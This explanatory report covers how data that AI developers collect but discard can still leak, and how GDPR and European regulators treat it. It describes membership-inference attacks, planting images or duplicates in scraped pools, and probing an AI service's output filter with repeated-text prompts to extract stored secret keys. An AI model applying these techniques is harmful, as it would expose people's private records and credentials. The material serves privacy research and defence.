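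After deleting the data, a developer can still give some information to people who ask, using the table of sites and dates it keeps. If the table showed that it had fetched 1,500 of a forum's 2,000 posts, for example, the developer could tell a member that there was about a three in four chance it had collected any given post, and when it deleted the posts it had collected. People with small personal websites would learn less, because the table combines such sites into a single row.

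A developer that kept page fingerprints could give a firmer answer to anyone who still has the exact text and sends it for comparison. A stranger with the text could ask for the same check, so the developer should answer only the person concerned. The developer would also have to justify keeping the extra record. According to the CNIL, how much source information is reasonable to keep depends on the case.

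### Erasure from a file and from a model

Erasing a page from a raw data store is an ordinary file operation that the developer can verify, though backups complicate it. The consultancy Forvis Mazars, summarising regulators' checks on how organisations handle erasure, lists trouble with backups in older systems, missing automatic deletion and requests that staff overlooked. A developer can fix these organisational failures.

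Training spreads the influence of each page across a model's parameters. The CNIL considers that developers generally cannot find everything a model has memorised about a person unless that person helps, for example by supplying prompts that reveal it. It regards retraining without the data as the most effective remedy. Where that would be disproportionate, it accepts robust filters that block personal data in the outputs, although these leave the information in the model.

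Whether the developer must act on a request depends on the sensitivity of the data, the risk to the person, and the cost. In the CNIL's examples, a developer may in principle refuse to remove a public figure from a large language model that informs users about public roles, but the developer of an insurance model that reveals the settlement of a named person's claim must in principle find a solution. The EDPB expects developers to consider unlearning methods as they improve, so a refusal that is reasonable now may not be reasonable later.

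The woman whose post the developer rejected should not face any of this, because her post never reached the model. The developer should check that this is true before telling her so. If it rejected her post as a duplicate, it may have trained on the other copy, and the 250,000 duplicates in the example are the discarded pages most likely to have a copy in the training set. It may also have used her post to train the filter, which is a model too, though a filter that outputs a score is much less able to repeat her words.

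The order of deletion also matters. If the developer removes a page from the training set but leaves it in the raw store, the next round of filtering can select it again, and a model retrained to honour an erasure request could then learn it again.

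## How discarded data can still leak

The model will probably reveal nothing about the woman whose forum post the developer rejected, since the developer never trained on the post. But researchers have found ways to learn that a developer collected a record, or used it to choose other data, even though no model trained on it and without breaking into the raw store. In most of the published tests, however, the attacker knew a good deal about the developer's methods or could add material to the pool before the developer collected it.

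Someone who can only query the finished model has to infer what the developer held, and the usual tool for that is membership inference.

### Membership inference

Membership inference is an attack meant to determine whether a given record was in a dataset. The attacker already has the record, for instance a copy of the forum post, so a successful attack reveals only the person's connection to the dataset. That connection can be sensitive if everyone in the dataset has the same illness or applied for the same benefit.

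The attack works because models tend to be more accurate and more confident on examples they trained on. A widely used version, the likelihood ratio attack (LiRA), measures this difference for one record at a time:

1. The attacker trains many stand-in models, called shadow models, on similar data. Half of them train on the record and half do not.
2. The attacker notes how confident each shadow model is about the record. This gives one range of values for models that trained on it and another for models that did not.
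3. The attacker queries the real model and checks which range its answer fits better.

Researchers report the results in two ways. The AUC (area under the curve) is the chance that the attack scores a randomly chosen member of the dataset higher than a randomly chosen non-member, so 50% is guessing and 100% is perfect. The true-positive rate at a fixed false-positive rate, which is more informative about harm, is the share of members the attack finds when the attacker sets the threshold to wrongly flag only a given share of non-members, such as 1%.

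Debenedetti, Severi and colleagues (2023) point out in *Privacy Side Channels in Machine Learning Systems* that the false-positive rate has to be low because most records that anyone might test are not in the dataset. As with the filter for medical details, false alarms can outnumber genuine finds. Suppose an attacker tests 100,000 posts, of which 1,000 are in the dataset. Finding all 1,000 at a 5% false-positive rate would bring 4,950 false alarms. Finding only 100 at a 0.1% rate would bring 99, so the attacker could be much surer about each flagged post.

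*Does Training with Synthetic Data Truly Protect Privacy?* (Zhao and Zhang, 2025) shows that a method can look safe on average while leaving a few records very exposed. Zhao and Zhang therefore test methods on deliberately mislabelled pictures, which models memorise strongly, as stand-ins for the most vulnerable records. In real data, such records are often outliers, so a page about a very rare disease may be much easier to detect than a typical one.

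### What the selection step gives away

Membership inference normally concerns the data a model trained on. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *CoLA*, extended it to data that a developer collected and rejected. They divide records into three groups:

- *Included data* (I) are the records the developer selected for training.
- *Excluded data* (E) are the records that entered the candidate pool but that the developer discarded.
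- *Outside data* (O) are the records that never entered the pool.

The selection ratio is the share of the pool that the developer includes. In the running example, it is about 0.21.

An attack on training membership tries to separate I from everything else. An attack on participation in selection instead tries to separate I and E from O, to find out whether the developer had the record at all. Li and colleagues give examples where this knowledge alone would harm someone, such as screening for HIV, recruitment for a clinical trial, or applications for welfare or credit. An attacker who also learns that the developer rejected the record, and roughly why, can narrow down the person's medical markers or financial position.

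Rejected records can still reveal information because they affect which other records the developer keeps. For example, if a pool contains many similar records, a selection method designed for variety may keep only a few of them.

The attack relies on the tendency of a selection method to keep choosing the same records. The attacker assembles a large body of records that includes the ones in question, divides it into overlapping windows and runs the developer's selection method on each window. A record's score depends on how often the method selects it:

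s = 1 / (1 + e^−(t − n/2))

Here n is the number of windows that contain the record, and t is the number in which the method selects it. A record that appears in 10 windows scores 0.95 if selected 8 times, 0.5 if selected 5 times and 0.05 if selected twice. The formula only rescales the count, so the attack amounts to ranking records by how often the method selects them.

The attacker must know the selection method and the approximate ratio. Li and colleagues consider this realistic because these details often appear in research papers, dataset documentation and material from companies that sell data-cleaning services. A developer could keep them secret, but that would conflict with the aim of telling people how it handles their data.

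Li and colleagues tested the attack on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten categories, and averaged the results over nine selection methods. They compared it with four older attacks that rely on the model's outputs, including LiRA.

| Selection ratio | AUC for participation | True positives at 5% false positives | AUC of the older attacks | Lowest possible AUC for discarded records alone |
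|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 61% | 14% | 51–52% | 52% |
| 0.4 | 82% | 43% | 52–55% | 70% |
| 0.6 | 97% | 89% | 52–54% | 92% |
| 0.8 | 92% | 92% | 56–62% | 61% |

The older attacks performed about as well as guessing, except at a ratio of 0.8, where LiRA reached 62%. Li and colleagues' attack did far better at most ratios, and they conclude that training on a subset of the data makes privacy worse.

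The participation figures combine included and excluded records, however, so they don't show directly how exposed the discarded ones are. The last column gives a minimum AUC for discarded records, calculated from the reported figures on the assumption that the test included both groups in proportion to their size. The AUC for a mixed group is the weighted average of the AUCs for its parts. At a ratio of 0.8, four in five of the collected records are training records. Even if the attack recognised all of those perfectly, the AUC for the discarded ones would have to be 61% to produce the overall 92%.

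The evidence that discarded records leak is therefore strong at a ratio of 0.6, moderate at 0.4 and weak at 0.2. At 0.2, the attack found 14% of the collected records, but training records made up 20% of them, so every record it found could have been a training record, and the discarded records could have been almost indistinguishable from outside data. The weak evidence at this ratio matters because developers of text models often discard most of what they collect, as the developer in the example does.

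In a separate test of training membership, Li and colleagues found 42% of the training records at the same false-positive rate. If the participation attack found a similar share, those records would account for roughly 8 of the 14 percentage points. The other 6 would come from discarded records, so the attack would have flagged roughly 7% of them, compared with 5% of records the developer never had.

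Even the combined figure leaves an attacker fairly uncertain. Suppose the attacker thinks there is a 10% chance that the developer collected a certain kind of record. Of 1,000 such records, the developer would have collected 100. At a ratio of 0.2, the attack would flag 14 of those and 45 of the other 900, so the chance that the developer collected a flagged record would be about 24%, up from 10%. At a ratio of 0.6, it would be about 66%.

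Li and colleagues got a similar result at the 0.2 ratio when they tried a second image collection and another type of model, with an AUC between 65% and 70%.

A bigger reservation is that the score doesn't depend on the model's answers. The attacker calculates it by rerunning the selection method, so it would be the same if the developer had deleted the model. It is therefore better evidence of which records the method tends to select than of what can be learned from a model, and a record can be of a kind the method tends to select even if the developer never collected it.

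It is also unclear why the method would repeatedly pick a record it originally rejected. Many selection methods score records with a model trained on the pool, and that model may score any record from the pool as familiar. This might explain the result at 0.6, but the experiment doesn't test it.

Li and colleagues also tested a version of the attack for attackers who don't know the selection method. It groups similar records and gives high scores to those that stay close to the centre of a group across many windows. On image models, its AUC was about five percentage points higher than the older attacks achieved. On Pythia-160M, a small language model, its AUC for participation was above 80%.

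The language result is less convincing than it looks. The benchmark removed non-members whose text overlapped heavily with members, so it filtered the comparison group rather than a developer's pool. A simple reference method that looks only at which words a text contains also beat every attack except the new one. This suggests that members and non-members in the benchmark differ in wording, and an attack that works from the text could be detecting that difference.

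### Data that guides the selection

A developer can also use private data to decide which public data to train on. For example, a hospital could use 1,000 patient letters as a guide set, searching a public dataset for the pages most similar to them and training a model only on those pages. This appears to protect privacy because the model never trains on a patient's letter.

Wahdany, Jagielski and colleagues found in *Curation Leaks* (2026) that guide sets can leak at every stage. They used six image collections as guide sets, including satellite photographs and images of tissue samples. The public data was a 12.8-million-pair version of CommonPool, the dataset in which Hong and colleagues found passports and résumés. In each test, the attacker tried to tell which records on a list of candidates were in the guide set.

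One selection method examined, nearest-neighbour, scores each public image by its similarity to the closest private image. The other, TRAK, estimates how much each public image would help a model with the private images and averages this over the whole guide set.

Developers sometimes publish selection scores along with a dataset. With the nearest-neighbour method, these scores reveal much about the private guide set, because each is a public image's similarity to the closest private image. Suppose a public image has a score of 0.83. A candidate whose similarity to it is exactly 0.83 was probably in the guide set. A candidate whose similarity is 0.91 cannot have been, because the score would then be at least 0.91. Repeating this comparison for millions of public images identifies many of the private ones.

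If the developer publishes the selected images but not the scores, the attacker can guess a guide set, run the selection, compare the result with the published one and adjust the guess. Wahdany and colleagues recovered every private image that had any influence on the selection. The attack could learn nothing about private images that were not the closest match for any public image. These made up 98% of the private images in the collection of tissue images and 34% in another collection.

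The attack is harder for someone who can only query the finished model. In Wahdany and colleagues' version, the attacker must plant images in the public pool before the developer selects from it. For each private image of interest, the attacker finds a public image that is very similar to it but unlike the other candidates, and gives it an unrelated caption, such as one about ratatouille. If the private image is in the guide set, the developer's method is likely to select the planted image. The model then learns to associate that kind of image with ratatouille, which the attacker can detect by querying it.

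For models trained on data that the nearest-neighbour method selected, this attack found up to 21.4% of a guide set of 100 satellite photographs, at a 1% false-positive rate. If an attacker initially gave each candidate a 10% chance of being in the guide set, a flag would raise that to about 70%. Attacks on models built with TRAK did even better against small guide sets, but their success fell sharply as the sets grew, because each private image then had less effect on the average.

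The 21.4% is somewhat theoretical, because in the attack itself Wahdany and colleagues only checked whether the selection method had picked the planted images. Training a large model for every test would have taken too much computation, so they checked separately that planted images leave a detectable trace. Five were enough in training sets of up to a million images. A real attacker would also have to read the trace correctly and get the images into the pool in time. The latter is realistic for a pool scraped from the web, because anyone can publish a page.

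### Adding noise to the selection

Wahdany and colleagues' proposed defence is differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much any one record can change a computation's output. The developer achieves it by adding random noise. The limit depends on a parameter called epsilon (ε) and a small allowance for failure called delta (δ):

P(result with the record) ≤ e^ε × P(result without the record) + δ

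A smaller epsilon means more noise and better protection. The formula also limits membership inference, because the true-positive rate can be at most e^ε times the false-positive rate, plus delta. At a 1% false-positive rate, an epsilon of 1 keeps the true-positive rate below about 2.7% for any attack. Once epsilon exceeds about 4.6, the limit at that false-positive rate is above 100%, so it no longer constrains the attack.

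Wahdany and colleagues attacked the selection scores for a guide set of 1,000 CIFAR-10 images at several levels of noise. The table gives the true-positive rate at a 1% false-positive rate, so guessing would give 1%.

| Epsilon | Nearest neighbour | Similarity to the average private image | TRAK |
|---|---|---|---|
| No noise | 98.4% | 1.6% | 100% |
| 1,000 | 85.9% | 1.6% | 100% |
| 100 | 5.4% | 1.6% | 33.2% |
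| 10 | 1.1% | 1.3% | 1.7% |

At an epsilon of 100, the noise stopped most of the attacks on the nearest-neighbour method and about two thirds of those on TRAK. At 10, the attacks did little better than guessing. But the formal privacy guarantee is almost meaningless at these levels, since e^10 is about 22,000. The table shows protection against only one attack, which Wahdany and colleagues built from noise-free runs of the selection. An attacker who allowed for the noise might do better.

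The noise also makes the selection of images less accurate, a problem they leave for future work. Similarity scores lie between −1 and 1, and under their formula for the nearest-neighbour method, the noise at an epsilon of 10 has a standard deviation of about 0.97. A developer that used this setting would protect its guide set, but its ranking of public images would be mostly random.

Averaging may reduce the need for noise. When Wahdany and colleagues compared each public image with the average of all the private images, the attack nearly failed without any noise (middle column). If noise is still added, the formula requires only a thousandth as much with 1,000 private images. However, the developer can no longer find public images that resemble one unusual private image. Averaging isn't sufficient by itself, since TRAK also averages and leaked completely. Wahdany and colleagues attribute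 this to the much larger number of values that TRAK calculates for each image, which leaves more room for individual traces.

Synthetic data can leak in a similar way. Zhao and Zhang tested dataset distillation, which compresses a large private dataset into a few artificial images that a developer can train on instead. When one method started from real private images and altered them, the attack found 18% of the most vulnerable records at a 0.1% false-positive rate. When the same method started from random noise, the attack found 0.24%, but the resulting model's accuracy fell from 84% to 73%. The EDPB suggests that developers consider replacing real medical posts with synthetic ones. A developer that does so should check how closely the generator follows the originals.

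### Deduplication as a source of leaks

Deduplication links one person's data to another's, because whether a page stays in the dataset depends on what else is in the pool. Debenedetti and colleagues showed in 2023 that an attacker can exploit this. Their clearest example concerns a developer that deletes every copy of a duplicate image instead of keeping one:

1. The attacker publishes a copy of the target image with a wrong label, somewhere the developer will collect it.
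2. If the developer also collected the original, its software sees two copies and deletes both. If not, the attacker's copy stays in the training set.
3. The attacker queries the model about the image. A model that trained on the wrong label usually repeats it, so if it does not, the developer must have had the original.

The original is then like the rejected forum post, because the developer collected it, discarded it and never trained on it. The attack still detected 98% of such images at a false-positive rate of 0.01%. Without the planted copy, LiRA detected 2.7%. This is much stronger evidence that discarded data can leak than the participation scores in *CoLA*.

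Keeping one copy helps, since the surviving copy may be the attacker's. With one copy kept, the attack found 41% at the same false-positive rate. But many developers also remove near-copies, which the attackers exploited as well. They made eight altered images that each counted as a duplicate of the target but not of one another. All eight survive if the target is absent, but the developer keeps only one of the group if it is present. This raised the detection rate to 90%.

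Debenedetti and colleagues also describe a text version of the attack that recovers a missing detail. Suppose an attacker knows the wording of someone's medical form except for the diagnosis. For each possible diagnosis, the attacker publishes a set of texts that overlap with the form. Software that removes repeated passages from documents then cuts the overlap only for the correct diagnosis, leaving a distinctive fragment that the model learns.

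The attacker must choose a target in advance, so these attacks would suit someone with a particular victim in mind better than someone looking for anyone's secrets. Planted copies must also reach the pool before the developer filters it. However, the attacker doesn't need to know exactly what software the developer uses, because the attack with a single exact copy works to some extent against every type of deduplication tested.

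### How deduplication breaks a privacy guarantee

A developer might train the model with differential privacy to try to avoid this problem. The usual method, DP-SGD, limits how much each training example can affect the model and adds noise at every step. Its guarantee applies to pairs of datasets that differ by a single record.

Deduplication can make that single record affect many others. Debenedetti and colleagues added 256 near-copies of one image to a dataset. The software removed the near-copies when the original was present and kept them when it was absent, so the two training sets differed by 256 records. The guarantee for one record therefore no longer described the protection given to the person in the original image.

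The whole system's measured leakage exceeded the training method's guarantee. When the guaranteed epsilon was 1, the actual value was at least 7.5. For guarantees of 1.5 and 3, the actual values were at least 17 and 22, respectively. Because epsilon is an exponent, these gaps are larger than they look. Ignoring delta, a result can be at most about 2.7 times as likely with a given record as without it at an epsilon of 1, but up to about 1,800 times as likely at 7.5.

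DP-SGD's guarantee is mathematically sound, but it applies only to the data that reaches the training step. The people concerned care about all the data the developer collected, and the epsilon stated for a training run gives no precise guarantee for records the developer filtered out beforehand.

*Provable Privacy with Non-Private Pre-Processing* (Hu, Sanyal and Schölkopf, 2024) shows how to include such filters in the privacy calculation. The simplest correction treats all the linked records as one group, but that group could be as large as the dataset, which would make the guarantee very weak. The paper's method instead measures how many other records can change when one is added or removed, and by how much. If each record has only a few near-copies, the extra privacy loss is small. If someone can plant hundreds, it can be large. A developer could estimate the loss by finding the largest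 clusters of near-copies in its pool before deleting them.

Debenedetti and colleagues still recommend deduplication because models memorise repeated text much more readily, and they consider leaving duplicates in place far riskier than removing them. However, *AttenMIA* (2026), which infers membership from a language model's internal attention signals, found that deduplication only marginally reduced its attack's success.

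### Leaks from lists and vocabularies

Some AI services check each output against their training data and block any text that matches. Such a filter contains a record of the data, and an attacker can test whether a passage is in it. Debenedetti and colleagues did this by repeating a passage several times in a prompt, so that any capable model would continue the repetition. If the model stopped or produced something else, the filter had probably blocked the passage because it was in the record.

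An output filter that stops a language model from repeating stored text can leak that text. Researchers showed this by extracting secret cryptographic keys, one fragment at a time, from a simulated service. They put 1,000 keys into the filter but did not train the model on them, and recovered about 90% of the keys with roughly 340,000 queries per key. All the information came from the filter, so a developer that builds its filter from the raw store instead of the training set could reveal pages it discarded. The safest approach is to leave discarded pages out of the filter, since the model cannot repeat text it never saw.

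A tokenizer, which splits text into the fragments a model processes, can also contain traces of data. Developers build its vocabulary from frequent strings in a sample of text. The vocabulary of GPT-2, an older OpenAI language model, includes individual Reddit users' usernames, which Debenedetti and colleagues recovered by querying the model. A vocabulary built before the last round of filtering can preserve strings from pages that the developer later discards.

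*Membership Inference Attacks on Tokenizers of Large Language Models* (2025) tests whether someone can tell from a tokenizer that a developer used a particular dataset. The attacks worked well, and better on larger datasets. A website with many pages is therefore easier to detect than one person's blog, unless the person's username appears often enough to get its own entry in the tokenizer's vocabulary.

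### Near-copies of a discarded page

A developer that discards a page as a duplicate may still train on the other copy, so membership inference can wrongly indicate that the model trained on the discarded page.

In *Near-Duplicate Families Break Exact-Record Membership Inference*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) took 200 news articles with naturally occurring near-copies, such as versions of an agency story in different newspapers, and trained a language model further on the copies but not on the articles themselves. A membership inference attack, which tests whether a text was used in training, wrongly flagged 99.7% of these unused articles as training data, when it should have flagged 1%. For articles without near-copies, the error rate stayed at 1–2%.

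Deduplication didn't solve the problem. Liu and colleagues removed texts that were at least 80% similar by their measure and trained the model again. The less similar copies that remained still made 92% to 99% of the unused articles look like training data, at a threshold meant to misclassify only 5%. With paraphrases that used different wording, the error rate was about 10%, so the effect comes mainly from shared wording.

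This limits what the woman on the forum could prove. If a test flags her post, the model has probably trained on the post or something very close to it, but the test cannot distinguish between the two. The developer could truthfully say that it discarded her page while her words remain in the model through a copy on another site. Liu and colleagues recommend that testers report exposure to a group of similar texts and make no claim about the exact record unless they can rule out near-copies.

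### Removing some records exposes others

A developer could try to solve these problems by removing the records that attacks detect most easily. Wahdany and colleagues tried this with a guide set of 5,000 images and the nearest-neighbour method. After they removed the most vulnerable 5%, a new attack on the scores was considerably more successful against the remaining images. Removing a random 5% made little difference.

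The removed images had been the closest match for 31% of the public pool. After their removal, other private images became the closest matches and determined the scores. More than 80% of the remaining images became more vulnerable. Researchers call this the privacy onion effect, because removing the outer layer exposes the one beneath it. *Discard the Dross and Select the Essential* (2026) cites it as evidence that a record's exposure depends on the data around it.

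Wahdany and colleagues found no such effect with TRAK. The attack became slightly more successful after either kind of removal, but only because the guide set was smaller.

Zhao and Zhang observed something similar in training data. They trained models on only 20,000 of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images. Some images that had been very safe when models trained on the whole collection became much easier to detect in the smaller set. A selection method that favours images that are hard for a model to learn leaked considerably more than random selection. It also kept 74% of the deliberately mislabelled images, compared with about 40% for random selection. Discarding some people's records may therefore protect them while putting the people whose records are kept at greater risk.

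The same can happen when people use their right to erasure. A developer must still delete their data, but its earlier tests may understate the risk to the people who remain, so it needs to repeat them after many deletions.

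## Where legal compliance and actual exposure come apart

A developer can satisfy a data protection authority and still expose people's data, or break the law without exposing any. When an authority inspects how a developer handles discarded pages, it looks at the developer's purpose, need for the data, legal basis and records. An intruder's success depends on which pages are still on disk and who can reach them, and an attack on the selection step depends partly on what the developer has published about its method.

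### Four versions of the example

| Version | What the developer does | Legal position | What an intruder could take |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compliant and exposed | Justifies its scrape, follows the deletion schedule, and has an intruder on day 5 through an unknown software flaw | Probably lawful | All 700,000 stored pages |
| Compliant and safe | Excludes poor sites after a trial, filters in memory and deletes rejects within a week | Lawful | Little beyond the training pages |
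| Unlawful and exposed | Keeps all 700,000 pages for 18 months without a plan, on a server with no password | Breaches storage limitation and the duty of security | All 700,000 pages, for 18 months |
| Unlawful and barely exposed | Publishes no notice, fetches 100,000 pages in languages it will never support and drops them in memory | Breaches minimisation and the duty to inform | None of the 100,000 pages |

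A developer can comply with the GDPR and still have its data exposed, because the GDPR does not require perfect security. In a 2023 case about a hacked Bulgarian tax agency, the CJEU held that a successful attack does not by itself prove that a controller's security was inadequate, although the controller must prove that its security was adequate.

The date of the theft matters as much as the legal position. Under the deletion schedule described earlier, an intruder would find these numbers of discarded pages:

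| Day of the theft | In live storage | Including backups |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 550,000 | 550,000 |
| 30 | 200,000 | 550,000 |
| 100 | 5,000 | 200,000 |
| 200 | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| 310 | 0 | 0 |

On day 30 the developer can truthfully say that it has deleted 350,000 pages from live storage, but anyone who gains access to the backups can still get all of them. A developer that kept everything would expose 550,000 discarded pages in a breach on any of these dates.

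A thief could scrape many of the pages in the raw store directly from the web. But the store also holds pages that people have since taken down, so a theft does the most harm to those who have tried to remove something. The store may also contain labels such as "medical" that sort people by their problems.

The developer that discarded the 100,000 pages while they were still in memory wronged the people who wrote them, even though nobody could steal the pages. Without a notice, those people could not object or ask what the developer had done. The GDPR protects people's control over their data as well as its secrecy, so low exposure makes a violation less serious but does not excuse it.

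### When a model counts as anonymous

The GDPR does not apply to anonymous information, so a developer can use an anonymous model without a legal basis. Under EDPB Opinion 28/2024, a model is anonymous only if the likelihood of extracting personal data about the people whose data trained it is insignificant, and so is the likelihood of obtaining such data through queries, deliberately or by accident. Both conditions must hold for every person, taking into account all the means that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use.

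Some models cannot be considered anonymous because of what they are designed to do, such as one tuned to imitate a particular person's voice. For other models, authorities should examine how the developer chose its sources, filtered the data and trained the model, and how well the model withstood attacks, including membership inference. A good test result is evidence that the model resists only the attacks the developer tried. A model that only employees can use may need less testing than a public one.

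The opinion leaves the status of discarded data unclear because its main text refers to people whose data was used to "train" the model, while its executive summary says "develop". A developer that rejects a page as a duplicate doesn't train on it, but does use it to develop the model. If an attacker can tell from the model that the developer once held the page, the model would fail the test in the summary but might pass the one in the main text.

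The opinion tells authorities to consult the most recent guidance on anonymisation, which in 2024 was ten years old. The EDPB's *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), a draft from July 2026, would replace it. Data passes the draft's test if it contains no unique record of one person, nobody can link it to other data about the same person, and nobody can draw a specific and meaningful inference from it. Data that fails any of these criteria needs further analysis.

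The inference criterion matters most for models. An inference is specific if it concerns one identifiable person. It is meaningful if it could affect that person's rights and interests, relies on the data under test and could not come from general knowledge. One way to check whether an inference relies on someone's data is to compare two results:

- A(D), which a process A produces from the original dataset D;
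- A(D′), which the same process produces from D′, the same dataset without that person's records.

The inference came from that person's data if it works only with A(D). For a discarded page, the result depends on what counts as D. If D is the 150,000 training pages, removing the woman's forum post changes nothing, because the post isn't among them. If D is the pool of 700,000 pages, removing her post can change which near-copies survive deduplication, and so change the model.

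The "original dataset" is better read as the whole pool, because the draft describes it as the information used to generate the data under test, and the developer uses the whole pool to produce its model. But the draft does not discuss filtered records, so a developer could argue for a narrower reading that excludes them.

Even on the wider reading, many traces would not count. The EDPB requires an inference to be reliable enough for someone to treat a person differently. In one of its examples, it considers a method ineffective because an analyst who estimates every employee's salary gets only one right and cannot tell which. By that standard, the participation scores in *CoLA* would probably fail at the example's selection ratio, but the attack with a planted duplicate could succeed. The inference must also matter to the person. Evidence that a scraper once held a public gardening post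 reveals little about its author, whereas evidence that a hospital's guide set contained someone's letter reveals that they were a patient.

The draft also ties anonymity to security. In another example, a media company wants to share anonymised data while keeping the originals on poorly protected servers. Hackers could plausibly obtain both and match them, so the shared data is not anonymous to them, and the company decides to improve its security before sharing. A developer that shares masked pages and keeps the unmasked ones in a poorly protected store of raw data has the same problem.

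### Unlawful collection and the finished model

Opinion 28/2024 also considers what happens to a model when the developer had no legal basis for processing its training data.

| Does the model retain personal data? | Who uses it? | Effect of the unlawful training |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | The developer | Depends on the case, and counts against the developer if it relies on legitimate interest to use the model |
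| Yes | Another organisation | That organisation should have checked the model's origins, including any ruling against the developer or any use of leaked data |
| No, because it is anonymous | Anyone | Should not affect use of the model |

An authority can still act on the original breach in all three situations. It may restrict the processing, fine the developer or order the developer to erase the unlawful part of a dataset. If partial erasure is impossible, the authority may order the developer to erase the whole dataset, the model or both, provided this is proportionate. The EDPB mentions retraining as a remedy authorities can take into account.

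None of the three situations covers pages that a developer collected unlawfully and never trained on. The nearest is the anonymous model, because the model contains nothing from those pages even if it retains data about other people. By that reasoning, unlawful collection of the 100,000 wrong-language pages should not stop the developer from using its model. An order to delete those pages would fix the problem, so an order to delete the model would be hard to justify as proportionate.

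That conclusion holds only if the legal defect is confined to the discarded pages. If the whole scrape lacked a legal basis, the 150,000 training pages were unlawfully processed too. If the developer used the rejected pages to train a filter, the filter is a model trained on unlawfully processed data, and the table applies to it directly. The main model may also have been trained on copies of rejected pages.

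The opinion deals with missing legal bases and does not analyse failures of transparency or data protection by design. Velli (2025), in *Processing Personal Data in the Context of AI Models*, points out that it does not cover special category data either. National law can add consequences. An Italian provision that the EDPB cites bars any use of data processed in breach of data protection rules, which would prevent a developer from reusing unlawfully collected, rejected data in a later model.

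### Raw data left open

The documented cases mostly involve databases left unsecured by mistake. In January 2025 the security firm Wiz found a database belonging to the Chinese AI company DeepSeek on the public internet without a password. According to Fortune (2025), it contained chat histories, and Wiz found it within minutes of starting to look. These were records from a running service, and the report does not show that DeepSeek trained on them.

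Axios' *Researchers uncover servers filled with government secrets* (2024) reported that the American contractor Veritone had left open two databases containing about 1.6 billion documents in total, including AI training data, employees' login details and data from US government customers. Veritone closed the databases within about a week of their discovery, but it was unclear how long they had been open. 404 Media's *Thousands of Internal AI Training Datasets, Tools Exposed to Anyone* describes a wider problem of owners leaving machine-learning tools accessible. A researcher said that such tools can expose training datasets and sometimes the raw data behind a model.

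These reports show that outsiders could read the data, but not that criminals copied it. They also do not separate data a developer used from data it discarded, so they are evidence about badly protected data stores in general.

Deliberate releases can expose data too. Truffle Security, which makes a tool for finding leaked passwords and access keys, scanned the public datasets on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models and data. In *Scanning 7.6 Petabytes of Hugging Face Training Data for Secrets*, Ayrey reports 221,303 working credentials in 6,003 datasets. The company has a commercial interest in this finding, but it checked with the providers that the credentials worked. The scan finished without errors on only about 670,000 of 815,000 datasets, so the true number is probably higher.

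One of the keys gave access to 393 gigabytes of personal data about an estimated 3.7% of the world's population, or roughly 300 million people. The firm says it did not read any stored data. A key in a scraped page can therefore expose many people who do not appear on it.

In the scan, 44% of the keys appeared in more than one dataset, and one key pasted into a chatbot conversation appeared in 1,131. Developers had copied a few large scraped collections, then filtered, deduplicated and republished them with the keys still inside. The owner of a key can make every copy harmless by cancelling it, but a person whose diagnosis or home address is copied has no similar remedy.

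### Security and notice duties

Article 32 of the GDPR requires security appropriate to the risk, taking into account the cost and the available technology. It mentions encryption, pseudonymisation and regular testing. The duty covers the raw data for as long as the developer keeps it, so storing the data longer also means paying to protect it for longer.

Security can also decide whether scraping has a legal basis. The EDPB's scraping guidelines give the example of an organisation that collects public voice recordings to build a voice generator and takes no additional measures to protect them or limit their misuse. The EDPB says the organisation cannot rely on legitimate interest. Storing raw data insecurely could therefore make its collection unlawful, even if nobody breaks in.

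After a break-in, the controller must notify its supervisory authority under Article 33 within 72 hours of becoming aware of the breach, where feasible, unless a risk to people is unlikely. A scraping firm that acts as a processor must tell the developer without undue delay. The notice to the authority should describe the kinds of people and records involved, with approximate numbers where possible. A developer that never made an inventory of its rejected pages would struggle to provide this in three days.

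Article 34 requires the controller to also tell the people affected if the risk to them is high. The controller need not do this if the stolen data was unreadable, for instance because the developer had encrypted it and the thief did not get the key. If contacting people individually would take disproportionate effort, a public announcement is enough. Most people in a raw store would have to work out for themselves that the announcement concerned them, so encryption would help them more than the notice would.

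A developer may also need to notify people about data it had considered anonymous. If the anonymity depended on a secret that a thief now has, such as the key to pseudonyms, the EDPB expects the organisation that suffered the incident to reassess the data and check whether Articles 33 and 34 apply.

### What sanctions have reached

Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, fined OpenAI €15 million in November 2024 over ChatGPT and ordered it to run a six-month information campaign. The Tribunale di Roma (2026), Rome's court of first instance, annulled the decision on 18 March 2026.

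The Garante had made five accusations against OpenAI. It said the company had not shown that it identified a legal basis before training its models, had informed people poorly, had no system to check users' ages, had not run an earlier information campaign and had failed to notify the Garante of a data breach. According to PPC Land, the breach, in March 2023, let some users see the titles of other users' conversations. The Garante accused OpenAI of failing to report the breach, but did not accuse it of violating the security duty in Article 32.

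The court decided only that the Garante, Italy's data protection authority, was the wrong authority. When a company has its main or only EU establishment in one member state, that country's authority leads on cross-border cases. OpenAI's Irish subsidiary gained this status in February 2024, while the Garante's proceedings were under way. The Garante argued that it could still punish breaches that had ended by then, and it had sent Ireland only the files on breaches it considered ongoing. The court held that it should have transferred the whole case.

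Because the court did not examine the other grounds, it did not decide whether OpenAI's training was lawful. The law firm ADVANT Nctm, in *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority's order* (2026), thinks the judgment is still, in practice, a defeat on the merits for the Garante. *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026), a Cross-Border Data Forum commentary, questions the size of the fine but finds the underlying breaches hard to dispute.

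Authorities have ordered companies to delete scraped data. In 2022 the Garante fined Clearview AI, which built a face-recognition database from online photographs, €20 million and ordered it to erase its data on people in Italy. Clearview disputed that European authorities had jurisdiction over it, so the order is better evidence that authorities can order deletion than that they can enforce such orders abroad.

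Besides engaging voluntarily with companies, Ireland's Data Protection Commission brought X before the Irish High Court in August 2024 over the training of Grok. X undertook to stop using EU users' public posts that it had processed between 7 May and 1 August that year, and the case ended in September when X made the commitment permanent. Such an undertaking can take effect much faster than a fine that a company challenges in court. X's main commitment, like the promises about private messages in December 2026, concerned training rather than storage.

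People can also sue for compensation under Article 82. The CJEU requires actual damage in addition to a breach of the GDPR, but the damage doesn't have to reach a minimum level of seriousness. In *Agentsia po vpisvaniyata* (2024), about personal details in a Bulgarian company register, it held that even a short loss of control over data can count as damage if the person proves they suffered it.

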